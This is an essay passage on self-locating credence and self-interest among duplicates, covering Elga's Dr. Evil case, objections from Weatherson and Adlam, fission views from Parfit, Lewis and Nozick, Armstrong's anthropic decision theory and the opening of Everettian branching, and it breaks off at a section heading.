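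She has this guarantee if and only if each observable alone determines the value of her variable. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. Their example is the temperature of a gas. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so one could measure it in either, and once the temperature is known, the details of one part give no further information about the other. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either observable as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable has to be recoverable from each of them. The result also holds approximately if the conditions do.

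"Which of the two matching men I am" fails this test. A twin's observations are the same whichever man he is, so nobody could recover the answer from them, and another model could predict everything he sees without a variable for it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that A's mark will carry over into somebody else's model. It still could if the other person was standing next to him when she made her model.

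To use the machine that pays by map coordinates, A has to place the mark himself. Let *p* be the probability he assigns to being the man the model labels A. If he wants as many coins as possible, an outcome (*a*, *b*) is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* to him. When *p* is one half, this equals the orbit average, so he will instruct the machine as an impartial man would, although he cares only about himself. When *p* is 0.9, he will send the money to A's coordinates. The orbit average always uses weights of one half, whereas *p* depends on what he has reason to believe about which man he is.

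## Credence about which duplicate one is

To tell a machine where to send his money, the man with the twin needs to know how confident he should be that a given position on the map is his. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence, and the best-known argument about credences of this kind is in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, who lives in a replica of the battlestation inside the Force's laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so he is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

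Elga thinks Dr. Evil should no longer be sure who he is, even if he replies that he is certain and doesn't care about duplicates. Dup feels just as certain and has the same apparent memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind, so Dr. Evil can't use those memories to work out which of the two he is. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the earlier waking. When he wakes and remembers no earlier waking, he shouldn't conclude that it is one o'clock.

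### The indifference principle

Elga calls two centered worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centers are in states that feel exactly alike at the marked times, apparent memories included. His indifference principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Dr. Evil should therefore have credence ½ that he is Dr. Evil and ½ that he is Dup.

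Without the same-world condition, the principle would require you to give equal credence to being a brain in a vat in some other possible world and being the person you think you are. Elga calls that absurd. Because the principle applies only to candidates in the same world, people who believe that nobody else in their world shares their experiences can still trust those experiences.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, noticed a gap in the principle's wording. Suppose O'Leary also doesn't know the exact half-life of some element and gives every exact value a credence of zero. Each centered world specifies an exact half-life, so all his centered worlds have credence zero. They therefore have equal credence, as the principle requires, even if he is certain for no reason that it is two o'clock. Weatherson makes the principle conditional instead. For any two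 similar centered worlds, your credence in each, given that you are in one of the two, should be ½. Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), defends a version of this but adds that its scope depends on what a world contains. If only the present exists, O'Leary's two wakings are not parts of one reality, and the principle doesn't determine how he should divide his credence between them.

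### Whether to surrender

Suppose holding out is worth 10 to the original and −100 to the duplicate, and surrendering is worth 0 to either. The table shows the result for a man who wants his own good and for a man who wants the original's good, whether or not he is the original.

| Choice and goal | If he is Dr. Evil | If he is Dup | Expected value at credence ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out, wanting his own good | 10 | −100 | −45 |
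| Hold out, wanting the original's good | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surrender, with either goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The selfish man should surrender. If *p* is his credence that he is the original, holding out is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 10/11 (about 0.91). So the threat works even if he is fairly confident that he is Dr. Evil.

The message gives someone a reason to surrender only if his goal is about "me". A man whose goal is about the original, by name, should hold out unless he is certain that he is Dup. If he is Dup, he will be tortured for another man's plans, but his goal gives no weight to that. On Kripke's account of names, Dup could well have this goal, since he inherited the name "Dr. Evil" along with the memories and may still use it for the original.

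Elga keeps the principle but dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing brains in vats that share his experiences, with a device to torture any brain that surrendered. At these values, one brain would be enough. Dr. Evil would have credence ⅓ in being each of the three candidates, so holding out would have an expected value of (10 − 100 + 0)/3 = −30, and surrendering (0 + 0 − 100)/3 ≈ −33. The Force could respond with more duplicates, and Dr. Evil with more brains.

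### A coin and a coma

The laws of probability don't imply the principle, as *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) points out, so Elga has to support it in another way. He imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep, and that Al and the duplicate wake in states that feel alike. To show that Al should then have credence ½ that he is Al, Elga adds a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it and duplicate Al however it lands. When Al wakes, he should accept three claims:

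1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent, because he knew the chance and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10 per cent, because the toss made no difference to the duplication.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10 per cent.

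The result follows by algebra. By the last two claims, "heads and Al" is one ninth as likely as either "tails and Al" or "tails and duplicate", so the two tails cases are equally likely. By the first claim, the tails cases total 90 per cent, so each is 45 per cent. "Heads and Al" is therefore 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "heads and duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is 5 + 45 = 50 per cent.

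The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which the researchers let only one man wake. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows exactly what the third claim supposes. Elga says this man has learned nothing about the coin, since someone was going to wake in this state either way.

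Suppose Al trusts his memories more than Elga allows, and would be 90 per cent confident of being Al if both men woke. In the coma case, his credence in heads should then be (0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), which is 50 per cent. This is odd, because he could work out the night before that whoever woke would think heads five times as likely as its known chance.

### Weatherson's objections

Elga assumes that two people whose experiences feel alike have the same evidence. Weatherson points out that many philosophers deny this. If seeing the moon's surface gives a person evidence that he is on the moon, Dr. Evil has evidence that Dup lacks, and he need not doubt who he is. Builes answers by requiring equal credence only between positions compatible with a person's evidence, and he leaves open what counts as evidence. This protects the equal-credence requirement, but on the view Weatherson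 describes, it no longer gives Dr. Evil a reason to surrender.

Another objection is that A can feel exactly like B, and B exactly like C, without A feeling exactly like C. In Weatherson's example, Dr. Evil puts a thousand copies of a student, Dakota, into a ring of cells whose colours shift gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. Neighbouring cells look the same, so each Dakota should think herself as likely to be in the next cell as in her own. If this reasoning is repeated around the ring, a Dakota in the green cell would have to think herself as likely to be in the red one, although she can see that her walls are green. Weatherson suggests avoiding this by counting two positions as similar only if they are indistinguishable from all the same positions.

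If Dr. Evil makes infinitely many copies of Morgan and numbers them, her credence in having any particular number must be zero, yet she is certain that she has some number. These credences violate countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Builes is willing to give up the rule, but he also offers a version of the principle restricted to finitely many candidates.

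That restriction doesn't deal with Weatherson's last case. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates of him as he was on arrival, and rolls again for both. He continues until the die lands on six, making twice as many duplicates each time. Odysseus knows that he faces a fair die, so his credence in torture should be 1/6. But the total number of Odysseuses will be 1, 3, 7 or some larger number, of whom Dr. Evil tortures 1, 2, 4 and so on, which is always more than half. Each total is finite, and the chance that the die never lands on six is zero. To keep his credence at 1/6, Odysseus has to reject the inference that if his credence in torture should be more than half given any particular total, it should be more than half overall.

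Weatherson finds that inference more plausible than Elga's principle. A defender of the principle can answer that the case requires an unlimited number of rounds. Suppose Dr. Evil stops after two and releases anyone left. There is a 1/6 chance that there is only one Odysseus and he suffers, a 5/36 chance that there are three and two suffer, and a 25/36 chance that there are three and none suffer. If we weight each Odysseus by these chances, 16 of every 96 suffer, which is again 1/6. The proportion returns to 1/6 because the count now includes histories in which nobody suffers.

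Weatherson mainly objects that Elga derives a precise probability from ignorance. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same probability, but O'Leary has no comparable reason to give one o'clock exactly ½. Weatherson would represent O'Leary's state by a range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1, and treat the two times alike by giving both the same range. For Dr. Evil, if the range is 0.4 to 0.6, the value of holding out is between −56 and −34, so he should still surrender. If the range is 0 to 1, the value is between −100 and 10, and he gets no advice. Builes objects that any range narrower than 0 to 1 is arbitrary, and that someone with the full range is, on the usual reading, no more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that he is in one room rather than its twin.

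Weatherson also uses ranges against the coma argument. Jane knows nothing about horses, but she knows that Mack rolled a fair die to choose which of six to back. When she hears that he won, she learns that the die landed on two exactly if horse two won, and her credence about the die becomes as vague as her credence about the horse. Al similarly learns that the coin landed heads exactly if he is Al. The analogy works if Al starts with a vague credence about who he is, but then waking has to make his credence in heads vague too, even though he knows the chance of heads was 10 per cent.

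### Whether other credences are permitted

Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, explore the view that we should favour candidates who are not deceived. If you instead gave every candidate equal credence, and cosmologists found good evidence that most beings with your experiences are short-lived brains formed by chance, you would have to reject their theory or conclude that you were hallucinating. Many defences of self-trust apply only to oneself. For example, a person may have to trust her own senses to inquire at all, but that gives her no reason to think that others are not deceived.

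They represent the bias by a discount factor that multiplies the starting probability of any deceived candidate. If Dup counts as deceived and the factor is 0.1, the reader's credence that he is Dr. Evil is 1/1.1 = 10/11. Holding out and surrendering have equal value at that credence, so any stronger bias would make him hold out.

The bias against being deceived causes a problem with coin tosses. Suppose an undeceived person exists on Monday, and then a fair toss decides whether Tuesday's only inhabitant is deceived (heads) or not (tails). On Monday, heads and tails should be equally likely. But if a deceived position gets 0.1 times the weight of an undeceived one, the two heads positions have a total weight of 1.1 and the two tails positions a total of 2. Heads therefore gets 1.1/3.1, or 35 per cent, before the day is taken into account. Dogramaci and colleagues can restore ½ by reserving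 some starting probability for never having existed, with more of it under heads than tails. They also admit that "deceived" is hard to define. If it means that a person's rational credences are inaccurate, the theory of rational credence refers back to itself.

Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that any credences that add up to one are permitted. Her thesis concerns pure self-locating uncertainty, in which all the candidates belong to one possible world and a person is unsure only which of them he is. Someone who wakes and wonders what time it is can draw on facts about how long people sleep, because a bodily process determines when he wakes. But no process determines whether someone is Dr. Evil or Dup, so there are no such facts for a credence to match. She also rejects the coma argument, because waking only one man turns a pure case into an ordinary one.

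In practice, she says, such credences reflect how much a person cares about each candidate. Suppose researchers replace someone with five copies, numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to her number while she lies in a coma. On waking, each bets on which number she has. All five think alike, so they make the same bet. Betting on 1 wins for two copies, which is best if all the copies' winnings matter equally. But people who care about copies in proportion to their mass will bet on 10, if that copy outweighs the two numbered 1 combined.

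Builes argued that unequal credences lead to a strange disagreement. If Dr. Evil thinks he is probably the original, Dup thinks the same of himself. They have the same evidence, yet each thinks the other is probably the one in danger. Adlam replies that this is a problem only if there is a single rational answer for them to disagree about.

Caring and credence recommend the same choices until the men learn who they are, but can recommend different ones afterward. A man who was sure that he was the original will surrender on learning that he is Dup, but a man who cared only about the original will have no reason to, since surrendering does nothing for the original. Likewise, a selfish man with credence ½ stops worrying about Dup when he learns that he is Dr. Evil, whereas someone who cared equally about both does not. This doesn't refute Adlam's claim, which covers only choices made before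 the men learn who they are. But concern for his double can't explain a selfish man's equal weights, and uncertainty about who he is seems to be the obvious explanation.

### Two vaccines and the independence axiom

Wei Dai, who posed the case of the hundred simulations, doubted that the usual theory of rational choice works at all for this kind of uncertainty. That theory relies on the independence axiom, which requires that, for any options X, Y and Z and any nonzero probability *p*, you prefer X to Y exactly when you prefer "X with probability *p*, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability *p*, otherwise Z". The possibility of getting Z should therefore not affect how you rank X and Y.

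In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Suppose exactly one vaccine works and each is equally likely to be the one that does. You and your copy will press the same button, so buttons A and B each succeed with probability ½, while C is certain to succeed.

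You rank "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B" equally. If your credence that you are the original is ½, button C seems to give you an even chance of each, so by the axiom it should be no better than button B. But you prefer button C to button B, which appears to violate the axiom.

The violation disappears when we describe the outcomes fully. Button A leads to "we both get A" and button B to "we both get B". A mixture of these would be a coin toss that gave both of you A or both of you B, and it would succeed with probability ½, as the axiom requires. Button C leads to a different outcome, "one of us gets each". The preference for C also disappears if you only want to be immune yourself, because each button gives you a ½ chance of immunity.

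Dai considered whole outcomes too, and objected that the probability of being the original then plays no role. That is true in this game, because the goal doesn't mention "me", but not in Dr. Evil's choice, where the same torture matters more to a selfish man if he is the victim. Centered worlds handle both cases, since each outcome includes what everyone receives and which person is marked as "me". Dai was right, however, that we can't score what happens to each copy separately and then take an average, because in this game the value of one person's vaccine depends on what the other gets.

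### When there is nothing to find out

Dr. Evil is on the moon and Dup is in a laboratory, so a truthful voice could end Dr. Evil's uncertainty about which one he is by telling him, "You are on the moon." If the whole history of the twins' world is symmetric, no description could end either twin's uncertainty.

If there are two centered worlds, Elga's principle still yields ½, while Adlam's view would permit any division of credence between them. But if centered worlds that match in every qualitative respect are identical, there is only one candidate, and the question "Which of the two am I?" is empty. If the man's goal is about his own qualitative situation, the choice among these answers can't affect what he does to pursue it. In a symmetric history, such a goal has the same value, *u*, for both men, so his expected value is *pu* + (1 − *p*)*u* = *u*, whatever credence *p* he gives to being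 a particular one of them.

His credence can matter only if something treats the men differently. The machine that pays by map coordinates does, and so it supplies a missing description, "the man whom the machine pays when someone enters this position." If he wonders whether he is that man, he is wondering about something definite.

Chance can also separate the twins. Suppose a fair process will put gold in exactly one of their gardens overnight. When he goes to bed, each man should have credence ½ that he will get it. He doesn't need the indifference principle for this, because the chance is ½ whichever man he is. If *p* is his credence that he is a particular one of the twins, his credence that he will get the gold is *p* × ½ + (1 − *p*) × ½ = ½. In the morning, before he looks outside, the gold is in one garden and he has learned nothing. Haecceitists can say that there are two possible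 worlds, one for each garden, and that the fair process still supports ½. For people who reject haecceitism, there is a single possible world with a lucky man and an unlucky one, so this is now a pure case, in which Adlam would permit any credence. She accepts that people may revise such credences in any consistent way, so she would have to allow a man to go to bed with credence ½ that he would be rich and, without any news, wake with credence 0.9 that he is.

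## Self-interest before and after being copied

Unlike the twins in the symmetric universe, who have always been two people, someone who is about to be copied is still one person, and his goals about himself have to carry over to two. Suppose a machine will divide Tom in his sleep, as an amoeba divides. Two men, Left and Right, will wake in the left and right beds, each with a body like Tom's and all of his memories. There is £900 under Left's pillow and £100 under Right's. Tom wants to be rich tomorrow, but it isn't clear how much of this money will be his.

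### Who Tom will be tomorrow

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that Tom can't be both men, because Left and Right would then be the same man, and they are two. Nothing favours one over the other, so the best description may be that Tom will be neither. But if the machine had produced only Left, Tom would have survived, and it is hard to believe that producing Right as well would kill him. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is relation R, which is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, rather than identity. As the lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* put it, Tom can survive as each man without being identical to either.

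On Parfit's account, nobody tomorrow will be Tom, so strictly speaking none of the money will be his. But he has the same reason to care about Left's £900 as about Right's £100. Relation R doesn't settle whether he should think of this as £1,000 in total or £500 on average.

Relation R may also hold more widely than Parfit intended. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that, as he specifies it, the relation holds between the two branches as well as along them. Presumably this is because a chain of overlapping memories leads from Left back to Tom and then forward to Right. In that case, Left would have the same reason to care about Right's money as about his own money tomorrow, and the two could never become rivals. But most people would expect Left to care more about his own £900 than about Right's money. To avoid this, Parfit could require that the earlier person's mental life cause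 the later person's, since neither copy's thoughts cause the other's, but he would have to add this condition to the relation.

Lewis replied to Parfit that there were two men all along. He thought of a person as a series of stages, and two persons can share stages as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Relation R connects stages and identity connects whole persons, as the lecture notes *Survival and Identity* explain, so caring about relation R need not conflict with caring about identity. On this account, two men are lying in Tom's bed tonight, one who will have £900 and one who will have £100. They share the thought "I want to be rich". Because the thought occurs in a stage that belongs to both men, it can't be a wish for one at the other's expense.

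Lewis considered a harder case, in which one of the two dies soon after the division. Before the division, they share a single desire to survive. The man who lives on gets what he wanted, but it is much less clear that the other does.

Ordinary moral ideas are also hard to apply to two people in one body. If Tom moves the £100 to the left pillow tonight, he seems to be making a harmless decision about his own money, but on Lewis's account one of the men in the bed has lost £100 to the other. Jacob Ross argued that we can't accommodate such cases without rejecting basic intuitions of everyday ethics, and that it doesn't help to deny that the original person ceases to exist. Noonan rejects both claims in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* and defends the view that two people were there from the start.

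Robert Nozick's theory identifies Tom with his closest continuer, the later person who best continues him on dimensions such as body and memory. If Left kept slightly more of Tom's original body, Left would be Tom, and Tom would have £900 tomorrow. If Right kept slightly more, Tom would have £100. In an exact tie there is no closest continuer, so nobody is Tom. Nozick let each person choose how much weight to give each dimension, but no choice of weights can break a tie between successors who match on every dimension.

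For ties, Nozick recommended seeing both successors through "Platonic glasses", as the nearest thing to one's own survival that the world provides, and caring about each as oneself. Parfit replied that this was wishful thinking, and that even if it were useful for Tom to believe that he would be both men, the belief would still be theoretically irrational. *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* (Cooper 2008) defends Nozick by appealing to his later account of rational belief, on which what a belief symbolises for a person counts alongside its credibility. But Tom doesn't need this belief to leave money under both pillows. He only has to care about the men who will find it, and this preference avoids Parfit's objection because it doesn't have to be true.

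None of these accounts gives Tom a reason to favour the left pillow. The rest of this section therefore assumes that, before the division, he cares equally about both successors.

### A button in each room

The next morning, each man finds a button in his room. Pressing it gives him 3 units of something he wants for himself and makes his twin lose 5.

| | Right presses | Right refrains |
|---|---|---|
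| Left presses | −2 each | Left 3, Right −5 |
| Left refrains | Left −5, Right 3 | 0 each |

Tom, who foresees all this, wants neither man to press. The total is 0 if neither presses, −2 if one does, and −4 if both do. The averages rank the outcomes in the same order.

In the morning, Left gains 3 by pressing, whatever Right does. If Right presses, Left gets −2 instead of −5, and if Right refrains, Left gets 3 instead of 0. The same is true of Right. If both press for this reason, each gets −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they get if both refrain. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is better for themselves end up worse off than if neither had.

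The copies' preferences differ from Tom's even though nothing surprising has happened overnight. Like Tom, each copy wants as much as possible for himself, but "himself" now refers to only one of Tom's two successors. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares such copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries.

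A person is dynamically inconsistent if their desires at different times predictably conflict. The online introduction *updateless decision theory* gives the example of people who repeatedly snooze their alarms. More distant rewards matter less to them, so the relative value of sleep and an early start changes as the morning gets closer. Someone who snoozes is in conflict with his earlier self, but Left is also in conflict with Right.

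This inconsistency is costly. If Tom expects both men to press, he would pay up to 4 units to have the buttons removed. In the morning, each man would still pay up to 2 to have both buttons removed, but he would also pay up to 3 to stop someone from removing only his own.

### Twins who choose alike

Left may nevertheless have a selfish reason to refrain. Right has the same character, memories and button as Left. If Left is sure that Right will do whatever Left does, Left expects −2 if he presses and 0 if he refrains.

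Left doesn't need to be certain that Right will choose as he does. Let *r* be the probability that Right makes the same choice as Left, whichever choice that is. For Left, pressing then has an expected value of 3 − 5*r*, and refraining has an expected value of −5(1 − *r*). Refraining is better whenever *r* is above 0.8.

This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcome one should expect on learning that one had done it. Causal decision theory instead evaluates an action by its effects. Left's choice has no effect on Right's, so a causal theorist uses the same probability *q* that Right presses whether or not Left does. Pressing is then worth 3 − 5*q* to Left and refraining is worth −5*q*, so pressing is better by 3 however confident Left is that Right will do the same.

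If the world is symmetric and its laws are deterministic, the two men will do the same thing, so it is impossible for only one of them to press. A causal theorist can accept this and still maintain that, when both refrain, each could have had 3 more if he alone had pressed. An evidential theorist will answer that anything that made Left press would have made Right press too. The two theorists disagree about what to hold fixed when asking what would have happened.

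Copies who reason causally get −2 each, and copies who expect to match get 0 each. The causal theorist can reply that this gives Tom a reason to make sure his successors expect to match, but gives Left no reason to refrain. That reply seems right about Tom, whether or not it is right about Left. Tom also has a reason not to rely on the match, because after a few hours of different experiences the men may be less likely to choose alike. If *r* falls below 0.8, even evidential copies will press.

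The copies can't do better by choosing at random. If each presses with probability *p*, independently of the other, each expects 3*p* − 5*p* = −2*p*, so the best value of *p* is zero.

Armstrong tries to extend this kind of cooperation to agents who are not identical. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach, and calls it self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. For example, if Left and Right both believe they will choose alike, each refrains, so the belief is true. If they both believe they will make opposite choices, each expects 3 from pressing and −5 from refraining, so both press and the belief is false.

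Under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using ordinary probabilities. Anthropic reasoning takes account of one's own existence or place in the world. Self-confirmation alone does not justify cooperation, because the assumption behind causal decision theory is also self-confirming. If each man believes that the other will choose independently and press, both will press. Armstrong prefers the cooperative linking because a common ancestor of the two agents, such as Tom, would want them to adopt it. For agents who are not identical, Armstrong claims only that his theory makes certain gains possible, and he admits that it also needs an agreed way of dividing them.

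### What a selfish copy should pay for a coupon

The button game always has two copies, and if they are certain to make the same choice, they will refrain whether they are selfish or care about each other. The difference between these goals matters more when the number of copies varies. In one of Armstrong's examples, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads or two identical people if it lands tails, each in a matching room. Everyone it creates can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks for the highest price, *x*, they should pay.

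In such cases, philosophers usually ask whether a newly created person's credence in tails should be ½ or ⅔. Armstrong avoids the question by using only the coin's chance, the fact that identical people decide alike, and what each person wants. For example, if someone cares about total wealth, buying the coupon at price *x* means a loss of *x* if the coin landed heads and a gain of 2(1 − *x*) if it landed tails. Her expected gain is ½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*, so she should buy the coupon at any price below ⅔ of a pound.

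If the coin lands heads, the machine might create somebody exactly like a selfish person instead of her, and her price depends on whether she cares what happens in that case. Armstrong describes two kinds of selfishness. A physically selfish person doesn't care what happens in a world where she doesn't exist, even if her exact counterpart does. A psychologically selfish person cares about whichever of them exists. If both exist, each kind of selfish person cares only about herself. Armstrong gives a probability of ¼ to heads with her created and ¼ to heads with her counterpart created.

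| Goal | Heads, she exists | Heads, her counterpart exists instead | Tails, both exist | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total wealth | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | ⅔ |
| Average wealth | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | ½ |
| Physically selfish | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | ⅔ |
| Psychologically selfish | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | ½ |

The price for average wealth holds only if nobody else exists. If the average also includes ten bystanders, the highest price rises to about 65p, and it approaches ⅔ of a pound as more are added. To get a price from the selfish payoffs, Armstrong also assumes that people should decide alike in any two situations with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs. He grants that a causal decision theorist could object, since this principle relies on the copies' decisions being linked, but he suggests that selfish people could accept it as a deal that each would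 want the others to keep.

An earlier version of Armstrong's paper gave only one price for selfish people, ½. Beluga's online post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* argues that they should pay up to ⅔. Beluga imagines two rooms, each containing a gnome who was there before the coin toss and who will adopt the goal of any human who appears in his room. A human is twice as likely to appear in a given gnome's room if the coin lands tails. A gnome who sees a human should therefore have credence ⅔ in tails and, if the human is selfish, advise paying up to ⅔. The gnome exists however the coin lands, so his calculation raises no anthropic puzzle.

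The same reasoning goes wrong when the humans care about total wealth. A gnome who sees a human would then value the coupon at ⅓(−*x*) + ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) and recommend any price up to ⅘, but the correct limit is ⅔. The calculation leaves out the gnome in the empty room. If he cares about total wealth too, he also counts the money that the only human loses on the coupon as a loss. Beluga thinks this correction isn't needed for selfish humans, because the gnome in the empty room has no human whose goal he could adopt.

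In the comments, another reader lets the gnome in an empty room adopt the goal of the nearest human, and the price falls back to ½. The gnomes' advice therefore depends on whether a selfish person cares about a counterpart who might have existed in her place, so we can't use it to determine which price is right for her. Beluga also argues for ½, because a person created after tails can't win anything from her twin. Beluga adds that she has no common past with the person who might have been in her room if the coin had landed heads, so she has no more reason to count that person as herself than to count the person in the other room.

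A selfish person who pays ½ faces a further difficulty. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, the one human is equally likely to be in either room. Before she knows which room she is in, she averages over the people she might be and turns down a coupon at 60p. If she then learns that she is in room B, only the outcomes in which someone is in room B matter to her. Tails is twice as likely as heads among those, so she is now willing to pay up to ⅔ and buys the coupon. Her price would rise in the same way if she learned that she was in room C, which is strange because the room has no effect on the payoff. A psychologically selfish person can avoid this by keeping to the price she would have set in advance. But she must then continue to count an outcome in which her counterpart is alone in the other room, even though she knows it didn't happen.

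The price of ⅔ for a physically selfish person depends on treating "she exists" and "her counterpart exists instead" as different outcomes. If the machine creates one person after heads, and the two possible people match in every qualitative respect, these outcomes differ only in who exists. People who reject haecceitism count them as one possibility, which can't be worth both −*x* and 0 to her. Putting the two possible people in different rooms would make the outcomes qualitatively different, but she would then need a reason to identify herself with one room's occupant.

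Armstrong's 2017 revision includes both prices for selfish people. He concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept and that people who can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so. He also thinks we should infer a useful notion of personal identity from a person's preferences, not the other way round. On that approach, we can't work out what Tom should want for Left by asking whether Tom will really be Left.

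### Changing the goal in advance

Copies who expect to choose alike can solve the button problem without changing their goals, but that expectation doesn't help when only one of them has a choice. In an example from a comment on Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, someone is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 for the other copy. Before being copied, the person would prefer that the copy choose 2 for the other, but a selfish copy will take 1 for himself.

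If Tom thinks Left and Right are equally likely to get this choice, each can expect 1 unit on average if the chooser is generous but only half a unit if he is selfish. So both successors are better off in expectation if Tom makes them generous before he knows which will choose. Once Left learns that he is the chooser, he would lose a unit by being generous and gain nothing. Tom therefore has to make the change before the division, while he still has a reason to.

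He could do this by binding his successors, for example by having someone remove the buttons. But he can bind them only in situations he foresees, whereas changing their goals would also cover situations he doesn't. Suppose each successor gives his twin's gains a weight of *k* and his own a weight of 1. He will refrain from pressing the button if 5*k* is more than 3, so *k* must be above 0.6, and he will be generous if 2*k* is more than 1, so *k* must be above 0.5. A successor who cares somewhat less about his twin than about himself would therefore do what Tom wants in both cases. But only equal concern always matches what Tom wants, because any weight below 1 will lead a successor to act against Tom's wishes in some choice, such as by taking 1 unit for himself when he could give his twin slightly more.

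Dai's agent, whose concern narrows with each observation, faces a similar choice. It could freeze its current values. Humans might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and rewind their values to an earlier state. Dai observes that rewinding them to before the first observation would make a person not selfish at all.

Tom's self-interest supports freezing. Tonight he cares about the men who will continue his life but not about strangers, so he has a reason to give both successors the goal "wealth for whoever continues from Tom", fixed as of tonight. Armstrong calls a similar attitude copy-altruism. A copy-altruist may want a chocolate bar to go to her rather than Cinderella, but doesn't mind if her copy gets it instead. Rewinding further would make Tom's successors give money to people he has no wish to help, so he would need a moral reason to do it.

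The argument also doesn't show that a person should stop caring about his own future. *The Anthropic Trilemma* expresses a suspicion that nothing connects one experience to the next, but also difficulty believing that caring about one's own future experiences is incoherent. Armstrong points out that even a selfish agent has to value some sufficiently close future version of itself, or we couldn't say that it makes decisions at all. Tom can keep doing that, since the division only changes how many future versions of him there are.

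Researchers in mathematical decision theory also study whether agents would preserve their own properties in this way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this "tiling" and gives conditions for it in agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory. In its usual form, that theory has agents follow the policy they would have chosen before making their observations. Tom's original goal, "as much as possible for me", fails a simple version of the tiling test, because he would not choose to pass it on unchanged to two successors who could harm each other.

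Tom's reason for changing his goal is clearer than what he should change it to. As long as there will be exactly two successors, adding up their wealth and averaging it lead to the same choices. But if a coin decides whether the machine produces one man or two, the coupon is worth ⅔ if he adds up their wealth and ½ if he averages it, so he has to choose between the two goals. His wish to be rich doesn't help him choose, because total and average wealth were the same when he had only one future. Adding up wealth would also give him a reason to have himself copied if each additional successor could earn money of his own, and averaging would not.

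The twins in the symmetric universe can't change their goals in this way, because they were never one person. Armstrong holds that how a decision problem came about shouldn't matter if the agents, the choices and the payoffs are the same. He uses this principle to treat people a machine has just created as if an earlier person had planned for them all. That is reasonable for copies who share a goal, since each would have wanted the plan. But selfish twins don't share a goal, and nobody who cared equally about both of them ever existed. They can still leave their buttons alone if they expect to choose alike. But if only one of them can choose, he makes no mistake by the standard of his own goal when he takes 1 unit for himself instead of giving 2 to his twin.

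## Branching in Everettian quantum mechanics

An imaginary machine gave Tom two futures. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everybody gets new futures all the time without noticing. The physicist Hugh Everett proposed this interpretation in his doctoral thesis, a version of which appeared in 1957.

Quantum mechanics uses a wave function to describe a system. When Alice measures the spin of a suitable particle along a vertical axis, she always finds it up or down. Before she measures it, the wave function can contain both possibilities, each with a number called an amplitude. According to textbooks, the measurement produces one of the two results at random, and the Born rule gives the probability of each as the squared size of its amplitude. At other times, the wave function changes according to a deterministic law, the Schrödinger equation.

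Everett dropped the random step and applied the deterministic law to everything, including measuring devices and people. If the particle's wave function contains both up and down, the device ends up showing both results, and Alice reads both. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, describe this as two copies of Alice, one who saw only up and one who saw only down.

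The copies don't interfere with each other because each result leaves many traces in its surroundings. Each part of the wave function then evolves as if the other were absent, a process called decoherence. Everettians call these parts branches, and the copies of Alice on them are her successors. The weight of a branch is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. If we give Alice's present branch a weight of 1, the weights of the branches that come from it add up to 1.

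Suppose Alice wants to be rich and has bet on up. She knows that one successor will win and another will lose. Everettians need to explain why she should treat the weights as a gambler treats probabilities, even though every result will occur.

### How branches differ from twins

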